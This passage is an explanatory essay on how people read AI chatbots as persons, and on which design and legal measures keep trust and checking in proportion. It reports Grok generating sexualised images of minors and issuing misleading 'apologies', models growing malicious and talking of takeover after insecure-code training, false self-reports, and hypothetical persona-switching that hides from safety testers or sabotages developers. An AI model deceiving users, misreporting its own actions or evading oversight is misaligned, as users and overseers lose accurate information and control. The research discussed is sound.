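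Some users responded to GPT-4o's retirement by building their own versions of it, much as the engineer had planned to do for his character. A company that retires a model can't stop people from recreating its persona on another model, where there may be nobody checking the replies.

### What attached users notice

People who spend hours a day with one system may notice faults that occasional users miss. If the travel firm replaced the model behind Robin without announcing it, a customer who talks to Robin every evening would be more likely to notice than one who asks about a refund once a year. Some of the comments after the August switch were useful reports of faults. One English-speaking user in *The GPT-4o Shock* wanted the old model back as an option because the new one struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

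Users who are attached to an AI model can notice a real change in it but misidentify what changed. Many described GPT-4o's successors as "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tests such claims by assessing several generations of OpenAI's models, and concludes that the change was not in empathy. Users could still have been reacting to a real difference that an assessment of empathy doesn't measure, such as shorter replies or fewer compliments.

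They may also pay more attention to a system's manner than to its accuracy. A customer who is fond of Robin might complain within a day if it stopped using her name, but not notice if it started giving the wrong refund deadline. Her complaint would still be worth investigating, because the same update could have caused both changes.

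## Does it help or mislead to explain an AI's conduct as a person's?

Users who called GPT-4o's successors cold were explaining a program's output by a character's temperament. Many journalists did something similar in January 2026, when they reported that Grok had apologised for generating a sexualised image of two young girls. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on his social network, X. A user had asked it to write an apology, and xAI itself had not issued one.

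### How a reply became a statement

In late December 2025, X users found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request and post the results publicly. One such image, of two girls, dates from 28 December. Three days later, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*, a user demanded an apology. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) quotes the request for "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok generated a letter that began "Dear Community", expressed deep regret, attributed the incident to "a failure in safeguards" and ended with a statement that xAI was reviewing the matter.

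On 2 January, Reuters reported on other replies from the chatbot, including one that read, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Mishra and Sriram, 2026, *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'*). The reporters asked xAI for comment and received the reply "Legacy Media Lies". The Canadian broadcaster CTV asked whether a spokesperson or the chatbot had written the statement, and received the same reply.

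Other outlets then adapted the Reuters story. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, quotes a Newsweek headline in which Grok apologises, a CNBC headline in which it is fixing its safeguards, and a subheading in The Guardian that credits the improvements to xAI. Ball thinks Reuters mistook the "Dear Community" letter for a company statement. The Canadian outlet CP24 published a version of the story that quotes only the other replies, but it contains the same error, because the chatbot had generated those too. Reuters later changed its headline.

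Some outlets did mention the user's request. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* mentions it in the story but not the headline. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* says Grok had "independently taken some responsibility", which is close to the opposite of what happened.

The reporters had some excuse, because xAI had used Grok's account for real company statements before. In July 2025 the chatbot posted antisemitic comments, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company's response from that account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes how xAI's staff used the account again a few days later to apologise. Anyone reading it therefore had to work out whether a given post came from the company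 or the chatbot.

### What readers didn't learn

The letter did not show what xAI thought. Techdirt reports that another user asked for "a defiant non-apology" and got one that dismissed the image as "just pixels". A newspaper that printed the first letter as xAI's admission could equally have printed the second as its refusal to admit anything. Musk's own position differed from both. According to Gulf News' *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable*, he held users legally responsible for any unlawful images they asked for, whereas the first letter had blamed the safeguards.

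The chatbot's replies also understated the scale, with one referring to "isolated cases". Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the eventual number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January.

A WIRED count on 6 January found at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or states of undress in under five minutes, according to Techdirt. Two days later X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still generated pictures for people without a subscription. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in bikinis and similar clothing (Kapoor, *Musk's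 xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot after the new rules and still got sexualised images of people, even when they warned that the people had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that the public account was producing fewer of them. xAI may have been working on a fix in early January, but the chatbot's replies were not evidence of this.

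Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, used its legal powers to ask X how it had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content, and how it decided what to do about their reports. In October 2026 Ofcom was still deciding whether X had met its duties. This is far slower than asking a chatbot, but the answers come from an organisation that made the decisions and can face penalties for them.

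### Grok as spokesman and as witness

The first of the coverage's two mistakes was to treat the chatbot's persona as the company's spokesman. Unlike a spokesman, the chatbot could not ask the engineers what had gone wrong, and the company had not authorised it to announce a repair when it generated the letter.

The second mistake was to take the persona's account of its own behaviour as evidence. People can make this mistake even when they know the account doesn't come from the company. In early 2026, lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage accused Google of infringing copyright by training its Gemini model on books. In their complaint, which Ball quotes, they claim that Gemini "confirmed" that its training material included N.K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. People usually remember what they have read, so an author's admission of having read a book is good evidence. Ball objects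 that a model can't look up what was in its training data, though he adds that researchers increasingly question the usual account of how models store that data.

The complaint also mentions that Gemini produced quotations from the novel, which are better evidence than its "yes". A model is unlikely to reproduce long passages exactly unless they were in its training data. The quotations might have come from reviews or fan sites, though, so the lawyers would still need Google's records.

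Marks and colleagues give stranger examples of false self-description. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model managing a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues explain that the model sometimes writes the Assistant as a literal human because it builds the character partly from the people in its training data.

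The same thing can happen less visibly in an ordinary complaint. When Robin tells the woman with the ticket, "I should have been more careful", it gives the reason a human clerk would give. She may conclude that Robin misread the current rules, even if the product never had access to them.

A self-explanation can still be a useful lead. If Robin's reply states that it used last year's rules, an engineer can check the product's logs to see which page it retrieved, and rely on the logs rather than the reply.

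### Who gets the blame?

Parker Molloy, who collected many of the headlines in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026), calls this kind of language a gift to technology companies because the chatbot gets the blame and the executives face no scrutiny. Freire and colleagues also warn that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Both arguments rest on the assumption that people blame an AI's builders less when they see a mind in it.

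There is some evidence that people who perceive a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Joo that found this. In Carro and Lagnado's own experiments, participants read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts. The researchers varied who had chosen the goal of making money and who had chosen the hacking. Between 50 and 60 people read each version, then rated the blame of the AI and its user on separate scales from 0 to 100.

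| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |

People blamed the AI more and the user less when the AI chose the crime. Most of that seems reasonable, since someone who only asks for money has done less wrong than someone who orders a bank hack. But the user got about as much blame in the third version as in the second, which is more surprising because in the third the user hadn't set the goal.

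In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants judged the developer to be an important cause of the harm. They saw the user as less of a cause than before, but their view of the AI's role did not weaken. So people could hold the AI responsible without forgetting its developer. However, the experiments varied the AI's autonomy rather than its persona, and the stories spelled out what everyone had done, whereas a newspaper reader who sees only "Grok apologizes" isn't reminded of the company.

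Courts have to settle the matter differently, because an AI system can't pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. In one case, a couple fell for a fake kidnapping after someone cloned the wife's voice from her TikTok videos. The jurors divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

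In the first round, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. When these jurors had to reassign that fault, they moved it to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of calculation.

Excluding the AI from blame can reduce a victim's compensation. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000, and a juror assigns 30% of the fault to the AI, 50% to the company and 20% to the user. When the juror can no longer blame the AI, the juror adds 20 points to the company's share and 10 to the victim's. Under a rule that reduces compensation in proportion to fault, the victim can then recover at most $90,000. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

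Nguyen and colleagues also describe a study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm machines had caused, but expected developers to pay more. These experiments therefore give less support to Molloy's fear that the developer will escape blame than to the possibility that users and victims will be blamed. None of the experiments tested her argument directly by comparing the same failure with and without an apologetic persona.

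### Asking what such a character would do

Thinking about a chatbot's character can be the best way to predict its behavior, even if the chatbot describes itself unreliably. This is the main claim of the persona selection model, which holds that training gets a language model to write one particular character, the Assistant. To predict what training will do, Marks and colleagues recommend that developers ask, for each training example, what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Training on the example should then make the Assistant more like that character in general.

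This would explain why models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests also began to generate text about harming humans or taking over the world, a result that surprised many researchers. A programmer who secretly puts security holes in a customer's code may well be malicious in other ways, and the model took on that kind of character. When researchers reworded the training requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the models no longer became generally malicious. A programmer who writes insecure code because the customer wants it is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to act rather than to bully when his parents praise him for playing a bully in the school play.

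In another example, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38. That was correct in the late nineteenth century, when people used those names.

Some of the evidence comes from inside the models. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger when narrow training had made the model broadly malicious. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern. This is better evidence than a resemblance between the model's replies and a villain's, because it shows that the pattern affects the behaviour.

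The account has more trouble with mistakes that no person would make. A model that is good at advanced mathematics may claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues suggest that such errors come from the author and not the character, as when a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water has a chemist get it wrong. That is plausible, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and other behaviour counts as the author's slip, few results could count against it. Many of its successes have also been in explaining things researchers already knew. Predictions that a developer writes down before training a model would be a stricter test.

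### Is there anything besides the character?

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does. At one end, the model is like an alien creature in a human mask, with its own goals and the ability to drop the mask. At the other end, the model is like a computer's operating system, in that it runs the character but has no goals of its own.

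A middle possibility is that the model develops a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking. The model could learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would need to want to keep the user talking, so a safety tester could question each one about its motives, get sincere answers and still miss the switching mechanism.

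Marks and colleagues give a similar example about honesty. A company trains a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might write a character who knows the results and lies, or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character lies, but the user is still misled.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message to continue, in which a user was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before the training that creates the Assistant, the model had treated the two outcomes as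 about equally likely. The model may have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may affect everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which explanation is correct.

### Describing the process instead

Critics of anthropomorphic language want people to describe what the software does. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology whom Ball interviewed, writes that models "are trained" instead of "learn", and that they generate output instead of saying things. She finds this difficult even after decades of practice, and checks her drafts for places where she has used "AI" as a noun. In the Los Angeles Times, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi advises people to ask a chatbot "How was that generated?" instead of "Why did you say that?" He thinks AI companies encourage the human comparison because it sells products and helps them evade responsibility.

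Careful wording would have prevented the Grok headlines, because "Grok generated an apology after a user requested one" isn't much of a story. But if people put Mizrahi's question to the chatbot, it has the same weakness as the question it replaces, because the answer will be more generated text. Process language can also hide the people involved. "Sexualised images were generated" doesn't imply that a chatbot has feelings, but it leaves out the users who asked for the images and the company that built the tool.

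Describing a model as a process is also less useful for some predictions than describing it as a person. A developer can't work out from next-word prediction whether training a model on insecure code will affect its answers about anything else, but can form a guess by asking what kind of programmer writes such code.

The persona selection model also gives developers a reason not to train a chatbot to describe itself as a mere tool. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its instructions secret. It can train the chatbot to say that it doesn't know them or that it can't share them. The first reply is false, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would produce a character more willing to lie about other things. They have a similar worry about training an assistant to deny that it deserves moral consideration. The model might treat the denial as a lie the company forced on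 the character, and write a character who resents the company.

This argument depends on whether the model represents the Assistant as having feelings, not on whether AI systems really have them. If the model does, training it to deny having feelings could have the same effect as training it to lie, even if the denial is true. This is a prediction from the theory. Researchers could test it by training one copy of a model to deny having feelings and another to reply that the question is unresolved, then comparing how honest the two are about unrelated subjects.

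Even if the prediction is right, users can still think of a chatbot as a tool. The argument is about what developers train the system to say about itself, so it doesn't apply to a teacher who tells pupils that a chatbot isn't their friend.

### Where the two sides agree

The persona selection model would have helped the journalists too. It predicts that when a user asks for a heartfelt apology, Grok will play a contrite character who expresses regret, accepts the blame and promises that someone is looking into it. It also predicts that Grok will tell everyone to log off if the user asks for defiance. Neither reply depends on whether anyone at xAI was reviewing anything, so someone who thought carefully about Grok as a character would have had good reason not to treat its promise as news.

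Being predictable doesn't make a character accountable either. Readers can often guess what a novel's villain will do next, but a real person libelled in the villain's lines would sue the author or the publisher. Similarly, the travel firm's engineers could correctly predict that Robin will promise refunds to upset customers, because a soft-hearted clerk would. The firm would still have to deal with the customers who had relied on the promise, and its position would be worse because it knew the promise was likely.

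The two sides disagree about how to treat the character. Marks and colleagues recommend that developers generally treat the Assistant as if it has moral status, whether or not it does, partly because a character who feels mistreated might sabotage its developer. Freire and colleagues worry that people who think they have duties towards an AI will see switching it off or modifying it as harming someone. Developers could follow Marks and colleagues' recommendation in training without mentioning it to the people who may have to switch the system off.

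## Which measures keep trust and checking in proportion?

The travel firm could stop Robin from apologising, display a notice that Robin is an AI, or send customers to the railway's own page before they see a deadline. Only the last measure shows them the correct date. Freire and colleagues, who reviewed many such proposals in September 2026, argue that developers should judge a measure by whether it reduces the harm they are worried about, not only by whether it makes the system seem less human. They also note that few of the studies they reviewed deliberately varied the human-like framing, so the case for most remedies depends more on reasoning than on trials.

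The people who build and describe these products have had little guidance. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, product managers and technical writers. The workers could list many hazards, but they had competing ideas of what "humanlike" meant. If a manager asked for a less human-like assistant, one designer might remove the face and another might stop claiming that the system reasons. Díaz and colleagues want companies to name the specific feature and hazard. The groups met in late 2023 and only four of the workers trained models, so practice at the large AI companies may be better by now.

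### Changing the words

Cooperman (2026), in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, blames the word "I" for turning a search for information into a relationship. Cooperman suggests leaving the speaker out altogether, as in "Could you please rephrase that", in response to the common objection that avoiding "I" produces clumsy sentences such as "The model was unable to understand the question". This takes almost no effort, but its benefit is less clear, because Cohn and colleagues found that "I" did not make a system seem more human-like. However, they changed only the opening phrase of each answer, and a chatbot that never used "I" might make a different impression.

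The effect of one cue can also depend on another. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Park and colleagues in which empathetic language made a chatbot seem more human when it openly called itself a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. The name may already have made it seem human. Removing the name but keeping the empathetic language could therefore reduce its apparent humanness less than a company expects. Results may also differ between countries. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, human-like features did not significantly raise ratings of human-likeness in Egypt, India or Japan, so removing them there might change little.

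There is more evidence on chatbots that claim to have feelings. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write both sides of 2,240 conversations. In most of them, the chatbot had instructions to behave like a companion, for instance by validating the user's feelings or by claiming emotions, a body or a bond with the user. In the first study, 628 Americans rated the chatbots, and in the second, 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria did the same. In both studies, the companion-like behaviour made people like the chatbot less and reduced their cognitive trust in it.

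A company might therefore be able to cut such lines without losing any trust. However, the raters were reading a stranger's conversation, where "honey" can sound presumptuous, and someone who has chatted with the same system for months may react to it differently. The ratings also don't measure whether people would have caught more errors without these lines.

### Notices and reminders

A notice that the user is talking to an AI is easy to add, and it prevents the serious mistake of believing that a person is there. It does less to prevent other mistakes. Anthis and colleagues cite studies in which boilerplate disclaimers had limited effect in real use. In Kleinert and colleagues' friendship experiment, people felt less close to a partner labeled as AI, but they still bonded with it.

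Repeatedly notifying people that a chatbot isn't human may even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or tell others at school, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. For someone isolated, a reminder that their one source of support isn't human could deepen their loneliness, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

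Laestadius and Campos-Castillo base their argument on research about attachment, not on trials of reminders. Two parts of it are also in tension. If users already know that the chatbot is an AI, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it, unless they had stopped thinking about that fact. The worry that reminders cause distress doesn't depend on users confiding more, and seems the stronger of the two. They want research on when to send reminders and when to withhold them, rather than an end to reminders, since one sent during a chat about recipes carries little risk.

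The content of a notice probably affects checking more than how often it appears. Suppose a passenger asks a chatbot called Robin about a ticket deadline. From the notice "Robin cannot see this railway's current rules", she can learn that the deadline may be out of date and what to check. "Robin is an AI" gives her no information about the deadline. Nobody seems to have compared these two kinds of notice.

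Freire and colleagues pass on three suggestions from the philosopher Jonathan Birch for making it clearer that a chatbot's persona is artificial. A short introduction could explain how human-like cues affect people. The chatbot could step out of character from time to time. Or the product could regularly invite users to change the chatbot's personality, as some video games do with their characters, so that users notice the personality is adjustable.

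The last suggestion could backfire. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as vibrancy and subservience, which they could adjust during conversations about stress, a nightmare or leading a team. Participants valued the control, but they also saw the chatbot as more human-like and reported trusting it more. The study only partly tests Birch's idea, because the researchers designed the sliders to suit people's tastes, not to dispel any illusion about the chatbot.

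Teaching people how the technology works does not always help either. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Van Brummelen and colleagues in which school students spent a week in programming workshops on conversational AI. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not see it as significantly less human-like.

### A persona to suit the task

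Another proposal is to keep a persona but choose one that encourages the right amount of doubt. Vasiliu and Guarese (2026), in *AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments*, tried this with experienced operators at a pharmaceutical manufacturer. A voice assistant talked them through maintenance tasks, either as a friendly senior colleague or as the machine under repair, which spoke in the first person and gave curt instructions.

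The colleague and machine personas produced no statistically significant differences in trust, usability or workload. In their comments, operators called the colleague calm and supportive, and the machine cold or even aggressive. They seemed to second-guess the machine more, and one became angry and "defiant" with it. Vasiliu and Guarese think this friction could be useful, and propose starting beginners with a friendly assistant that becomes plainer as they gain skill.

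The experiment doesn't show that the friction was useful, because the instructions were correct and nobody failed the tasks. Doubting correct instructions only slows the work. A plant would need to insert some wrong steps to find out whether the curt persona helps operators catch them. It would also need to check whether workers stop using an assistant they dislike.

One result had little to do with persona. The researchers gave operators a "secure password" at the start of each task, and nearly all of them said it aloud when the assistant later asked for it. They may have been trusting their employer, which had provided the assistant, more than either persona. If so, rewriting the persona would not change the habit, and the company would do better to forbid its assistants from asking for passwords and to tell staff about the rule.

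### Memory, warmth and disagreement

*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, *AI & Society*, 2026) examines the settings behind a chatbot's character. It starts from reports of people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. It treats a chatbot's output as testimony, like a friend's word about something you haven't seen. The "dials" are settings, such as memory and interpersonal stance, that change how much weight the user gives that testimony.

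Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him. He asks a warm, agreeable chatbot about it on three evenings, and each time it agrees with him. He assumes that it would be twice as likely to agree if the plot were real, so he doubles the odds each time, from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9 and finally 8:9, or about 47%. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement is equally likely whether or not there is a plot, and he should still be at 10%. A dial that made the chatbot disagree more would help him only if it disagreed when the evidence was poor, because random objections are as uninformative as constant agreement.

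Memory could add to the effect by making the agreement sound like the judgement of someone who knows him. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) use the term "contextualisation" for tailoring an explanation to a person's background and earlier conversations. They note that researchers have identified personalisation as a persuasive strategy in politics.

*Playing with the dials of belief* proposes that clinicians could use deliberately configured AI agents to support wellbeing, but warns that extremists or political campaigns could use the same configurations to win people over. It therefore argues that governance should cover who controls the settings. The proposal is theoretical and relies partly on an analogy to psychiatric drugs. It still needs experiments that change one setting at a time and measure what people come to believe.

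Users could hold some of the controls. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit accounts about teenagers and companion chatbots, recommends letting users inspect, correct, pause, reset or end what a companion has stored about them and their relationship. Some of the accounts describe distress after changes to a chatbot's memory, so a reset can also be distressing, though probably less so when the user chooses it.

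### Stated uncertainty, and judging first

Freire and colleagues suggest a banner that tells users when confidence in an answer is low and recommends checking it independently. A poorly targeted banner can be worse than none, and they add that developers can't just copy the model's own expressions of confidence into the banner, because those aren't calibrated.

Suppose 20 of Robin's next 100 answers are wrong, and customers check 40 answers at random and always spot an error when they check. They catch about 8 errors. Now the firm puts a banner on 25 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, and customers check only those. They catch 15 errors while checking fewer answers. If the firm had placed the 25 banners at random, customers would catch only about 5, because they would have stopped checking the other answers. The firm should therefore measure how many of Robin's errors the banner covers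 before launching it.

A stronger measure is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two designs that made people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance in an experiment with 199 people, compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject them. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

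People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can still change their minds. Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' population quiz gave their own answers first and often switched to the advice. Answering first suits only people who have some basis for an answer. The manager's staff can decide what a refund letter should contain before reading Robin's draft, but the woman with the ticket would be guessing a date. For her, the equivalent is to see the railway's page before the AI's answer.

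### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly chosen disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make people aware that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is clear from the context. Freire and colleagues note that the information has to come at the beginning of the interaction.

The Act deals with human oversight separately, in Article 14, and only for systems it classes as high-risk. Their interfaces must let the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed these duties. For high-risk systems, the deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 if they are stand-alone, such as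 those used in hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 if they are built into regulated products.

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must show a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is an AI and that it's time for a break. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover Robin at the travel firm, but it could cover a Robin that someone talks to every evening for company. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day. It also requires one every three hours during continuing use, and both rules apply whatever the user's age.

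China's measures on human-like AI interaction services have been in effect since 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to tell users prominently that they were dealing with an AI, and to remind anyone who had used a service for two hours straight to take a break. The final measures may differ on these details.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticise recurring notices like those in New York and California. The three-hour rule reaches the heaviest users, who may include the loneliest. None of the notices would have corrected Robin's refund deadline. Of the rules described here, only Article 14 directly concerns a person's ability to overrule and stop the system, and it does not take effect for more than a year.

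### A drone outside a closed station

No trial has tested the proposal that a speaking machine should announce who operates it and whether a human is on the line, but there are good reasons for it. Freire and colleagues describe Maeda and Stark's concept of "illusory oversight", in which chatbot users assume that the company is monitoring the conversation more closely than it is. People under a drone could make the same assumption with worse results. For example, a swimmer might think that a pilot has already seen a drifting child.

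The following design is invented, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A railway has closed a station because of flooding, and an AI system picks the street where replacement buses will stop and announces it through a drone. The drone hovers above the corner where passengers have to turn, and repeats this:

"This is an AI announcement from Northline Railway. The station is closed. Buses leave from Mill Street, behind the library. The signs at the gate show the same directions. A controller can see the drone's pictures but cannot hear you. You can get help at a blue help point."

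This message takes about 18 seconds at 150 words a minute. The operator's name comes first because people walking past may hear only the opening. The message has no greeting, no name for the AI and no "I". From the sentence about the controller, passengers learn that shouting is useless and what they can do instead. In immediate danger, the railway should give only its own name and the instruction, and leave the rest for later.

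The voice should be clear, recognisably synthetic and the same on every drone. Freire and colleagues suggest voices that don't perfectly reproduce human intonation, to remind listeners that a machine is speaking. But people in Becker and colleagues' experiment found the natural voice easier to understand, so the railway should test how many words passengers can make out over the noise of the rotors. It shouldn't use Robin's voice, because passengers who trust Robin on other subjects might carry that trust over to the drones. If the controller takes over the microphone, a tone and the words "A member of staff is speaking" should mark the change, and another announcement should tell passengers when the AI resumes.

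Passengers can't verify a drone's message from anything the drone provides, because an impostor can copy all of it and even read out a phone number that an accomplice answers. They have to check the message through a channel they already trust, such as the sign at the gate, the number printed on their ticket or the railway's app, which should list every drone in the air and its current message. Staff have to update all of these before the drone speaks, which delays the first announcement by a minute or two. The railway should also publicise that its drones never ask for names, passwords or payment, given how readily the pharmaceutical operators spoke theirs aloud.

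The controller sees a map, the drone's pictures, the exact words of the next announcement, and the bus company's message with the time it arrived. The screen labels the software "announcement system" and gives it no face. The controller reads the bus company's message and marks a street on the map before the screen shows the street the AI chose. If the two choices differ, the drone makes no announcement until someone has phoned the bus company.

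Suppose the controller and the AI each pick the right street 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 400 closures, the AI alone would send passengers the wrong way 20 times. Both would be wrong about once (400 × 0.05 × 0.05), and just one of them would be wrong 38 times, each of which means a phone call and a delay. Comparing their choices helps less if both rely on the same outdated message, and doesn't help at all if the controller sees the AI's choice first and copies it.

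One button silences the drone at once, without any reply from the AI. Some passengers will already be walking after a wrong announcement, so the same button also plays a fixed recording, "Ignore the last directions. Wait for staff," and alerts the staff at both streets. The system logs each announcement, the choice the controller made before seeing the AI's, and the time of any correction, so the railway can trace the decision if a passenger who missed the last bus complains.
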